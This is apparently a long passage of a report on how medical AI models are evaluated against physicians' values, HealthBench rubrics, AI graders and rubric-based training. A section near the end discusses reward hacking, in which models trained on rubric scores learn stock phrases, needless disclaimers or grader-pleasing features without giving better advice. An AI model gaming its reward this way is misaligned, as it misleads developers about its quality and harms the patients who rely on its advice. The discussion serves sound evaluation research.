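The value weights depend on the tags, and tagging takes judgment. One doctor may think that putting a patient on a ventilator against their wishes violates both autonomy and nonmaleficence, while another may think it violates only autonomy. To test how much this mattered, Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the cases again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, and only 17% were between "promotes" and "violates".

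The researchers then estimated every profile again with the new tags. The order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same, with 59 of the 66 pairs of models keeping their order. The ranking of values within each model was far less stable. Six of the twelve models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values.

The test was also mild. The researchers changed a tag only if most of the physicians who reviewed it agreed on a different one, which happened for 38 of the 400 tags. They kept the original for another 142 tags on which there was no majority. The eight physicians had also helped build or approve the original cases. Even so, changing fewer than a tenth of the tags gave half the models a different top value. A statement such as "this model puts beneficence first" therefore needs much more caution than "this model is further from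 the physicians than that one".

The order of distances is more stable partly because the new tags shift the physicians' profile as well as the models'. As with the reworded descriptions behind the disability weights, the people who wrote the materials influenced the results even though others made the choices.

### When patients state their values

A doctor's own priorities matter less if the doctor listens to the patient. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether language models change their advice when patients say what they want. The study used two cases based on notes from Medicaid patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of twelve statements, such as that quality of life matters more than its length. Four models recommended treatment and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to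 5.

| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations usually changed by a point or less. In ValuePrism, the models' explanations also mentioned most of the values on both sides of a dilemma, while their recommendations hardly varied. A patient who reads "I understand that quality of life matters most to you" therefore can't infer that the advice would have been different if they had held other values.

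It is harder to tell whether the shifts were too small. No doctors answered the same questions, so there is no standard for how far a stated preference should move the advice. Some treatments are right for almost anyone, whatever they prefer. The scale also limits how far a score can shift. A model that starts at 2.0 can move down by only one point for a patient who wants less treatment, while GPT-5.2 could move down by 2.5. Basu ran each combination once and describes the study as a pilot. The models also rated themselves, so a change in the score may not match a change in the treatment.

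For the chest discomfort case, Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more notice of the patient. Two of them, asking it to score each treatment against several criteria and asking it to disclose its own leanings, raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift.

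When Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden phrases in ValuePrism's cases without changing their meaning, three models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of trials. When they reversed a phrase, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%. The models evidently respond to what patients want and not just to the wording. But they kept their usual choice in more than three-quarters of trials with a reversed phrase, perhaps because the other considerations in the case still favored it.

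### Labels for a model's values

If models differ in their priorities, their users might want to know how. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who also worked on the glucose study and ValuePrism, has proposed a label that would tell them, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The trade article *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes the proposal, called "Values In the Model". The label would show, for example, whether a system's recommendations tend towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether they put autonomy ahead of preventing harm. Developers would have to disclose any deliberate tuning, such as training a hospital's system to recommend more procedures.

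The rest of the label would come from testing. The group wants a large library of dilemmas, with separate answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others. A label could then show that a model's answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The cases would need regular replacement because they would eventually appear in models' training data.

The label is a good remedy for hidden tuning. A system built for a hospital that earns money from scans might recommend an MRI to a man with back pain, while one built for an insurer might advise him to wait. Both recommendations are defensible, so he could not detect the motive from the advice alone.

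Labels that summarise a model's general priorities are harder to get right. The retagging of ValuePrism shows that a model's top value can depend on who tags the cases. Basu found that GPT-5.2 rated its own advice a full point more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient, so a single description of how aggressive its advice is would have been wrong for at least one of the two patients. A label would be safer if it reported what the model recommended in a few named dilemmas, next to the share of patients and clinicians who chose the same. Readers could then judge which values were involved.

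### Physicians as the standard

ValuePrism presents the physician panel as a point of comparison and doesn't claim that the panel's choices are correct. But publishing how far models are from physicians encourages people to treat the closest model as the best one, and developers may train their models to reduce the distance.

Physicians are a good comparison group because they know what treatments do to people, have a professional duty to the patient, and answer for their decisions. A model whose advice almost no doctor would give is worth investigating, even if the doctors turn out to be wrong. A panel's range of views is also a more lenient standard than a single correct answer, since it allows for disagreement among competent doctors.

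The main objection is that the patient has to live with the result. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) make this point in the title of their article, *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*. Doctors' priorities can differ systematically from their patients'. For example, heart trial investigators considered death much worse than a stroke, while patients over 85 thought the opposite. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that doctors' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences do. A model trained to match doctors would learn those beliefs too.

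It would also matter which doctors the model matched. ValuePrism's panel was made up of unpaid volunteers with an hour to spare, recruited mainly through academic medical centres in one country. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes that such preferences have no single gold standard. He proposed measuring how well a model can be brought into line with whatever standard its users choose. This is a different test from measuring how closely it matches one panel. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, also called for an international effort to record clinical decisions in many settings, covering both what people decide and what they think they should decide. The second is important because doctors don't always endorse their own habits.

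A difference between a model's choices and doctors' choices can reveal little by itself, as a study of diabetes drugs shows. According to Vanderbilt University's *Large language model GPT-4 compared to endocrinologist responses on initial choice* (2025), endocrinologists prescribed metformin in 21% of cases where the patient had impaired kidneys or a history of digestive trouble. GPT-4, by now an old model, did so in 2.9%. Metformin often upsets the stomach, and doctors avoid it in severe kidney disease, so the model may have been too cautious or the specialists not cautious enough. Finding out would require evidence about these patients' outcomes and their own views on whether a cheap, familiar drug is worth the discomfort.

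The same division applies to the GRI. Specialists are better placed than patients to judge how often mild lows lead to a severe one, but patients who have woken up confused and sweating from a low know more about how bad it is. The GRI's weights combine both judgments, and only clinicians supplied them. If a model's ratings differ from the clinicians', the model could be making a medical error about the risk, or its ratings might be closer to patients' views of how much the experience matters.

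In ValuePrism, following doctors and following patients conflict less than this argument suggests. Each case states what the patient or family wants, and overriding those wishes is tagged as a violation of autonomy. The physicians together gave autonomy the largest share, and all twelve models gave it a smaller share than the physicians did. On these dilemmas, moving a model closer to the physicians would generally make it do what patients ask more often.

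The conflict is sharpest when doctors doubt that the patient's stated wish is free. The proposal for labels includes a case in which a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Of the clinicians asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 53% put preventing harm first and 47% put her autonomy first. Fourteen language models were also divided. A benchmark that took the majority as the right answer would mark a model wrong for agreeing with nearly half the clinicians. Patients' own views would not easily settle the matter either, because people ill with anorexia may well answer differently from people who have recovered.

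## Physician-written rubrics as scores and training rewards for AI

In ValuePrism, a model chooses between two recommendations, but most people ask chatbots open questions and get several paragraphs back. To grade such replies, researchers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points. The best-known medical collection of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Each rubric is a composite index like the Apgar score, in which the criteria are the items, the points are their weights, and the points are added up. HealthBench has a different list of criteria for each conversation, while the Apgar score uses the same five items for every newborn.

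### From criteria to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. According to Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. That is about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. An AI grader decides which criteria the reply meets. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, the score compares the points for those criteria with the maximum possible:

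score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

In an invented example, a user writes that their father's face drooped and his speech was slurred for half an hour. He seems better now, and the user asks whether he can sleep it off.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | – | met |
| Explains that stroke symptoms can fade and return | +5 | – | met | met |
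| Asks when the symptoms began | +3 | – | met | met |
| Recommends giving aspirin at home | −8 | – | – | met |
| Score | | 10/18 = 0.56 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Score if every criterion counts 1 or −1 | | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Reply A gives the father the one instruction he needs, while B is informative but leaves him at home. A would score higher than B under the physicians' point values, but lower if every criterion were worth the same. Reply C recommends aspirin, which could worsen a bleed in the brain, yet it ties with A because its extra explanations earn enough points to offset the bad advice. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, recommend flagging safety-critical errors separately, so that they would remain visible whatever the total score. They have not yet tested their rubric.

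Dividing by the maximum also makes a point's weight depend on how many other criteria the physician thought to list. The ten-point ambulance criterion supplies 56% of the available score here, but it would supply only 20% in a rubric with 50 positive points, so ten points don't express the same importance in every conversation.

### Who set the points

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics set the points for each criterion. OpenAI also collected 60,896 judgments from physicians to measure their agreement, but these physicians only marked criteria as met or not met, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgments therefore don't show whether a second physician would have given the ambulance criterion 10 points or 7.

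In a much smaller project by Ismail and colleagues, clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician checked each rubric, including its weights. Pooling the published counts over all five scenarios shows what would have changed if every criterion had been worth the same number of points.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
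|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points earned | 31% | 34% | 43% |
| Share of criteria met (equal points) | 33% | 36% | 45% |

Giving every criterion equal points raises each model's score by about two percentage points and doesn't change the ranking, much as Dawes found with equal weights in prediction. The weights also varied little, since the clinicians rated 108 of the 184 criteria as critical.

Ismail and colleagues instead emphasise that the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. However, there were only ten trivial criteria, and the models met a similarly low share, 26% to 43%, of the 65 criteria with weights of 3 or 4. The models evidently do worse on clinical substance than on formatting, but there is little sign that they do worse on the more important clinical criteria than on the less important ones.

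### Current scores and the successor

OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32% for GPT-4o, 60% for o3 and 67% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. By November 2026, the benchmark no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) dropped HealthBench for this reason after running the same eight models on eight shortlisted benchmarks.

OpenAI released the successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026, again working with physicians. It has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. According to *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated its rubrics over three phases, so no single physician's view decides a score. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that about a third of the conversations come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses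 in the models, and that the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model handles 60% of ordinary questions well.

*InclusionMed* breaks down the scores of ten leading models by the kind of expertise a task requires. The table shows three of its six categories.

| | Median of ten models | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 | 51.3 |
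| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 | 41.9 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all three. The wide range for safety and ethics matters to anyone choosing a model, because models with similar overall scores can have very different safety and ethics scores.

Physicians themselves do poorly on these tests. In OpenAI's first results for HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while the standard GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each case. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians found that the answers met an average of only 10 criteria.

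A rubric lists everything its authors would like to see in a reply, which is more than a doctor normally writes. When a model outscores physicians, it therefore shows that the model covers more of the list, which is useful, but not that patients would do better with it. Long replies have an advantage for the same reason, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length to reduce it.

### Why physicians disagree about the same reply

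The 60,896 judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply checked against one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", physicians would often agree by chance, so this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38. The judgments involve only 34 criteria that several physicians had already accepted as important, so the disagreements are about whether a reply meets a criterion, not whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

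Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, which means few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Another 15.8% comes from differences between criteria, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance.

They treat this remainder as noise in physicians' judgment, but it also includes real differences between replies. If one reply plainly meets a criterion and another plainly misses it, that adds to the variation even when all the physicians agree. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is on average half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the small effect of strictness, disagreement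 over particular cases makes up about 59% of the total variation, which is still the largest part but less than 81.8%. Differences between replies that physicians agree on make up about 23%.

Missing information was the best explanation Borgohain and Mariathas found for disagreement between graders. In a subset of conversations that physicians had labelled separately, graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on how to judge a reply to an unclear message than a reply to an open medical question.

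Clearer conversations would therefore help, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the text of the replies explain little more. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion between physicians and how much from each physician's own inconsistency. Having physicians regrade the same cases would separate the two. The distinction matters because averaging more physicians' grades would remove inconsistency, but lasting differences of opinion would remain and should probably show up in the benchmark.

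Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians instead of individuals. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45 who were more senior. Both groups judged the same 82,500 combinations of reply and criterion, covering 11 models. The researchers measured agreement with *macro F1*. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines the share of the first group's uses of that verdict that the second group matched with the share of the second group's uses that the first group matched. Macro F1 averages the results for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

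Agreement ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's replies to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. Zheng and colleagues found that disputed replies were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A model's style might therefore affect how reliably physicians can score it. But the number of physicians also differed between models, so some of the range may come from who did the grading.

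### How AI graders work, and how researchers check them

An AI grader usually receives the conversation, one reply and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Ordinary software then adds up the points. The grader does not set the weight of each criterion, so the scores would reproduce any mistakes in the physicians' weights even if the grader agreed perfectly with physicians on which criteria were met.

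Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same replies. OpenAI's grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709, while physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* fairly describes this as about the level of agreement between doctors, though that level is not high.

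Zheng and colleagues tested three graders against both of their groups, whose macro F1 with each other averaged 0.772 across the 11 models.

| Grader | Macro F1 with the first group | Macro F1 with the second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other, probably because it is more consistent than they are, just as Goldberg's models were more consistent than the psychologists they modeled.

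Graders with similar agreement rates can still differ in strictness. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Replacing the physicians with GPT-5.1 would therefore lower the average score by 14 to 17 percentage points for the same replies. The ranking of the models is more stable, though GPT-5.1 and the trained grader had only two models in common in their top three.

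Some reported agreement between AI graders and clinicians is partly circular. Ismail and colleagues found that three AI graders matched the study's clinicians on 93% to 95% of verdicts. But when at least two graders disagreed with a clinician, the researchers asked the clinician to review the verdict again. Any clinician who then sided with the graders raised the agreement. A grader that marked every criterion as unmet would also have matched the clinicians 62% of the time, because the models being graded failed most of the criteria.

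Averaging several AI graders can't cancel the errors they share, so a panel corrects fewer mistakes than one might hope. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two cheaper classifiers on nine sets of human-graded material. On the HealthBench set, the three main language models matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time. Across all the sets, the language models repeated more than 85% of either classifier's most confident errors. They would have repeated about half if their errors had been independent of the classifiers'.

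### Clearer rubrics, closer graders

When AI graders disagree, a natural response is to rewrite the criteria they disagree about. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) with five graders from three companies. They found the criteria that split the graders most and had an AI model rewrite them. They used human ratings only to check the results.

| Material | Change in agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
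|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, like kappa, but works for any number of judges. The researchers measured agreement with people by rank correlation for the news summaries and by macro F1 for HealthBench. Only the first figure in the table is a statistically reliable change. On the summaries, the rewriting made the graders agree more with each other but not with the experts. On HealthBench it improved neither kind of agreement, but this was a limited test because the researchers rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria and had no suitable examples to add to them.

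The rewriting also had little effect on the summaries when Han and Kim applied it to randomly chosen criteria, so the extra agreement came from targeting the disputed ones. The graders seem to have come to interpret each criterion the same way, though not necessarily as the experts did. Students in the Delphi experiments similarly moved much more towards one another than towards the truth. A team that revises a rubric until its AI graders agree should check the revised rubric against physicians before relying on it.

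### When the score becomes a reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several replies to the same message, a grader gives each one a score, called a *reward*, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the high-scoring ones.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, wanted to avoid writing a new rubric for every training conversation. They grouped similar HealthBench criteria, with experts checking the groups, and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. An AI model selects the criteria that are relevant to each message. The reward ignores the physicians' points:

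reward = (positive criteria met − negative criteria met) / number of criteria selected

In the stroke example, this formula gives reply A 0.25 and replies B and C 0.50 each. Training would favour the reply that leaves the father at home and the one that recommends aspirin over the one that only advises calling an ambulance. A fourth reply that met all three positive criteria and didn't mention aspirin would get 0.75, and full marks under the physicians' points. If the model learns to write that reply, it makes no difference which set of points the developers used.

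This may be why equal points worked well. Yang and colleagues tested their trained models with HealthBench's original criteria and points. The models did better than models trained with generic or AI-written rubrics, and about as well as those trained with the physicians' own rubrics. The test is not fully independent, because the 29 criteria were derived from HealthBench and an AI grader also scored the results. But the advantage over generic and AI-written rubrics held on a Chinese benchmark with a different kind of rubric.

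Including irrelevant criteria did more harm than giving every criterion equal points. On held-out conversations about health data, the small Qwen3-8B model scored 0.345 with only the relevant criteria and 0.051 with all 29. Including an irrelevant criterion in effect gives it a positive weight when its weight should be zero.

Yang and colleagues also warn of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. A model might learn stock phrases, add needless disclaimers, or concentrate on whatever the grader detects easily. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem in simulated tasks, including controlling a diabetic patient's glucose, and found that more capable systems often earned a higher reward from a flawed formula while doing worse at the intended goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), who also used a glucose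 simulation, define reward hacking as a case where the reward correlates with the real goal during normal behaviour, but optimizing the reward breaks that correlation and leads to worse results than normal behaviour did.

### Errors that appear only under optimization

A small error in a score's weights can become important when a system optimises the score. For example, halving the weight on mild lows in the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) barely changes how it ranks a varied group of patients, but it could matter if a system chose insulin doses to minimise the index. The example below uses invented figures for a patient with no very high or very low readings.

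| Dose | Time in mild highs | Time in mild lows | GRI | GRI with the weight on mild lows halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1% | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 27% | 2% | **26.4** | 24.0 |
| 3 | 24.5% | 3% | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 4% | 27.6 | **22.8** |
| 5 | 21.5% | 5% | 29.2 | 23.2 |

The system chooses dose 2 with the original weights and dose 4 with the altered weights, which doubles the patient's time in mild lows. Once an optimizer has made all the easy improvements, it can reduce highs only by adding lows, and the ratio between the two weights determines where it stops.

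Errors in how many points criteria get relative to each other matter in the same way for chatbots whenever a reply can't satisfy every criterion. For example, a short reply may not have room for both a warning and a full explanation. Doubling the points for every criterion doesn't change how replies rank.

Another such error is giving too much weight to criteria that are easy to meet. All 30 criteria in ClinConsensus count equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious different errors are. The models met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 39% of the case-specific ones. In about half of the cases, a reply could reach the benchmark's threshold of ten criteria by meeting general ones alone. Only about 1% of the replies that passed had no case-specific content, but those models weren't trained on this score. Training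 on it would encourage replies that pass on general criteria alone.

Leaving a criterion out of a rubric gives it a weight of zero. This does little harm while good qualities go together, since a careful, accurate reply is usually tactful too. But once a model trains on accuracy and completeness alone, nothing in the reward stops it from becoming tactless. Developers can create a weaker version of this pressure without training on a rubric. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* states that the company measures its progress in health with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and any developer that uses such scores to choose between versions of a model selects for whatever the rubrics reward.

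Training a model on a grader's scores also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Wrongly crediting a few replies has little effect on a model's average score, but training makes those replies more common. The published agreement between graders and physicians comes from replies by models that had not been trained against the grader, so it may overstate how reliable the grader is after training. A second AI grader may well make the same mistakes, so physicians would need to read some of the trained model's replies.

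## Building a reference value function step by step

The points in a HealthBench rubric reflect the views of the physicians who wrote it. A team that wants a firmer basis for its reference value function can build one in nine steps, each with a precedent in medical indices. Suppose a team wants to test how AI models advise patients about blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The project and its numbers are invented.

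### Target, cases and judges

The team starts by *stating the target and the use*. It might want to know which drug saves more lives or which outcome patients would rather avoid, and it should say which takes priority if the two conflict, as the SOFA-2 protocol did for content validity and predictive validity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on models for people who disagree, argues that researchers should also state how a model ought to respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. This team decides to measure how people weigh a stroke against a serious bleed. Every case gives the expected number of strokes and serious bleeds, so a model can't lose marks for misjudging the risks.

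The next step is to *sample cases that separate the competing values*. If a drug reduces both strokes and bleeds, everyone will recommend it whatever their weights. The English QALY weights are based on health states chosen to allow an estimate of the loss for every level of every problem. The blood thinner team can hold the benefit at 10 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients and vary the number of bleeds. A judge who accepts 25 bleeds and refuses 30 is treating a stroke as 2.5 to 3 times as bad as a bleed. With only two cases, at 5 and 60 bleeds, the same judge's weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.

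Hospital records would be a convenient but poor source of cases, because the risks of stroke and bleeding both tend to rise with age. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12% drew their test items only from data that was easy to get.

The team must then *choose and describe the judges*. For QALY weights, *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports that Swedish guidelines prefer the values of people who have the condition, while many other countries prefer those of the general public. The team should also state whether the judges rated their own health or a hypothetical state, because a stroke survivor rating life after a stroke is answering a different question from a patient who imagines having had one. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* reports that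 a meta-analysis found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical health states, but that patients gave higher values when they rated their own health.

### The question and the weights

The next step is *choosing the question*. The disability weights show how much this matters, since infertility got a weight of only 0.011 when researchers asked which of two people was healthier. The blood thinner team could ask which event is worse or whether the judge would recommend the drug. The second is better here because the AI models will answer that question.

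The team could also ask for the weights directly. *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a way of asking people how important each aspect of health is to them. Using both methods reveals contradictions. Someone who says that a stroke is four times as bad as a bleed, but refuses a drug that prevents 10 strokes and causes 15 bleeds, either misunderstood a question or cares about something the cases leave out.

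To *fit the weights*, the team can use regression, as the builders of the Crohn's Disease Activity Index did. A suitable model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w_S × strokes prevented − w_B × bleeds caused

where p is the chance that a judge recommends the drug. The ratio w_S / w_B is the number of bleeds that the judge treats as equal to one stroke. It is worth trying more than one model. Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, fitted the English QALY data with and without interactions, and to each kind of answer separately as well as to both together.

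The team should also fit a model to each judge's answers separately before pooling them. If half the recommendations for a drug are favourable, the judges may all be undecided, or they may be split into two confident camps that disagree. A regression on only the pooled answers gives the same result in both cases.

### When the judges form two camps

Suppose ten judges consider a stroke four times as bad as a serious bleed, and ten consider the two equally bad. The average is 2.5 to 1, a ratio that none of the judges holds. The table applies each set of weights to two drugs, with benefit and harm per 1,000 patients expressed as the equivalent number of serious bleeds.

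| Drug | Ten judges at 4 to 1 | Ten judges at 1 to 1 | Average of 2.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 10 strokes, causes 30 bleeds | 40 − 30 = +10: give it | 10 − 30 = −20: don't | 25 − 30 = −5: don't |
| Prevents 10 strokes, causes 20 bleeds | 40 − 20 = +20: give it | 10 − 20 = −10: don't | 25 − 20 = +5: give it |

For each drug, the average matches the advice of only half the panel. An AI model that always agreed with the first ten judges would get the first case wrong, and one that always agreed with the other ten would get the second wrong.

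The average itself also depends on how the team writes down the answers.

| What the team averages | Resulting weight of a stroke, in bleeds | Drug that prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds per stroke (4 and 1) | 2.5 | give it |
| The same numbers, using the geometric mean | 2.0 | exact tie |
| Shares of 100 points given to strokes (80 and 50) | 1.86 | don't |
| Strokes per bleed (0.25 and 1) | 1.6 | don't |

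All four rows use the same twenty opinions. The median doesn't help much, because with an even split any number from 1 to 4 is a valid median. If one judge switched sides, the median would become 1 or 4.

Statistics alone can't determine which average is right. *Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (2017) draws on voting theory and welfare economics for criteria. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, argues that a table of QALY weights is a major instrument of democratic participation, with consequences for how researchers combine people's preferences and whose preferences they count. On that view, choosing an average resembles choosing a voting system.

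### Three alternatives to the average

The team could report the spread of the judges' answers. All twenty judges would give a drug that prevents 10 strokes and causes fewer than 10 bleeds, and all would refuse one that causes more than 40. The team could then use the function to mark a model right or wrong outside the range of 10 to 40 bleeds, and accept either recommendation inside it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes a similar approach called *Overton pluralism*, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers instead of picking one. However, one eccentric judge can widen the range a great deal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of support before an answer counts as reasonable, and the team would have to choose that level too.

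The team could also keep a separate function for each group. Karim, Craig and colleagues (2023), in *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, modelled hidden groups with different priorities in a Peruvian survey of QALY weights. With two functions, the team can tell a model that a patient fears a stroke four times as much as a bleed, then check whether its advice changes to match. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to adopt a given perspective *steerable pluralism*, and warn that broadly defined groups can lead to stereotyping. For example, a model that guesses a patient's priorities from their age will often be wrong, when it could have asked the patient.

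The remaining option is to score a model against the distribution of answers. Half the panel would give the drug that causes 20 bleeds, so a model with *distributional pluralism* would recommend it half the time. The models in Chandak and colleagues' ValuePrism test did not behave this way, since they were just as consistent on cases where the physicians disagreed as on cases where they agreed.

Matching the distribution is a sensible aim for a model that simulates a survey, but an odd one for medical advice, because two identical patients would get different recommendations by chance. The team could instead ask the model what share of the panel would give the drug, and score that estimate. The estimate can reflect disagreement among doctors without making each patient's recommendation random.

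If judges rate whole replies, the team must also decide how to combine their ratings. Suppose one camp gives a reply 9 out of 10 and the other gives it 2, while both give a second reply 5. The first reply has the higher average (5.5), but the second has the higher minimum. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula with one adjustable parameter that can score replies by the average, the minimum, or anything in between. They note that the formula assumes a 5 means the same to every judge, which may not be true.

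For blood thinners, separate functions seem best when a case states the patient's priorities, and the spread seems best when it doesn't.

### New cases and new judges

The team then has to *test the function on new cases and new judges*. In *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) tested models of QALY weights on new judges by fitting the models to 1,017 people's answers and then re-estimating them from another 1,229 people's answers.

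Testing on new cases can show that the formula is wrong, for example because judges refuse any drug that causes more than 35 bleeds, however many strokes it prevents. Testing with new judges can show that the original panel was unusual. The team should also show some cases to the same judges twice, because inconsistent answers limit how accurate any function can be. If a judge recommends a particular drug 80% of the time, at random, two of the judge's answers will match 68% of the time. The best possible function will always predict that the judge recommends the drug, and it will be right 80% of the time.

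### How well a human judge would score

An AI model that agrees with the panel's majority on 80% of cases may be doing badly or very well, depending on how often a human judge would agree with that majority. The team can estimate this by leaving out one judge at a time and scoring that judge against the majority of the others.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a formal test. They leave out one judge at a time and compare that judge with the AI on each case. Whichever agrees with more of the remaining judges wins the case, and a tie counts as a win for both. They then test whether the AI wins about as often as the judge does, with an allowance that lets it fall slightly short because AI costs less to use. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half the judges. The allowance makes sense for someone who wants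 to save money on human raters, but a team testing a model's values has no reason to grant it.

When a panel is split, it is important to score answers by the share of judges who agree rather than against the majority. Suppose twenty judges agree on 60 of 100 cases and split into the same two camps of ten on the other 40. When the team leaves out a judge, the rest oppose that judge ten to nine on every disputed case, so each judge scores 60% against the majority. An AI that always answers like the first camp gets 60% when the judge left out is from that camp and 100% otherwise, for an average of 80%. It seems to beat every judge by 20 points, although ten of them gave exactly the same answers. If the team averages the shares of judges who agree, the AI gets 80% and each judge 79%.

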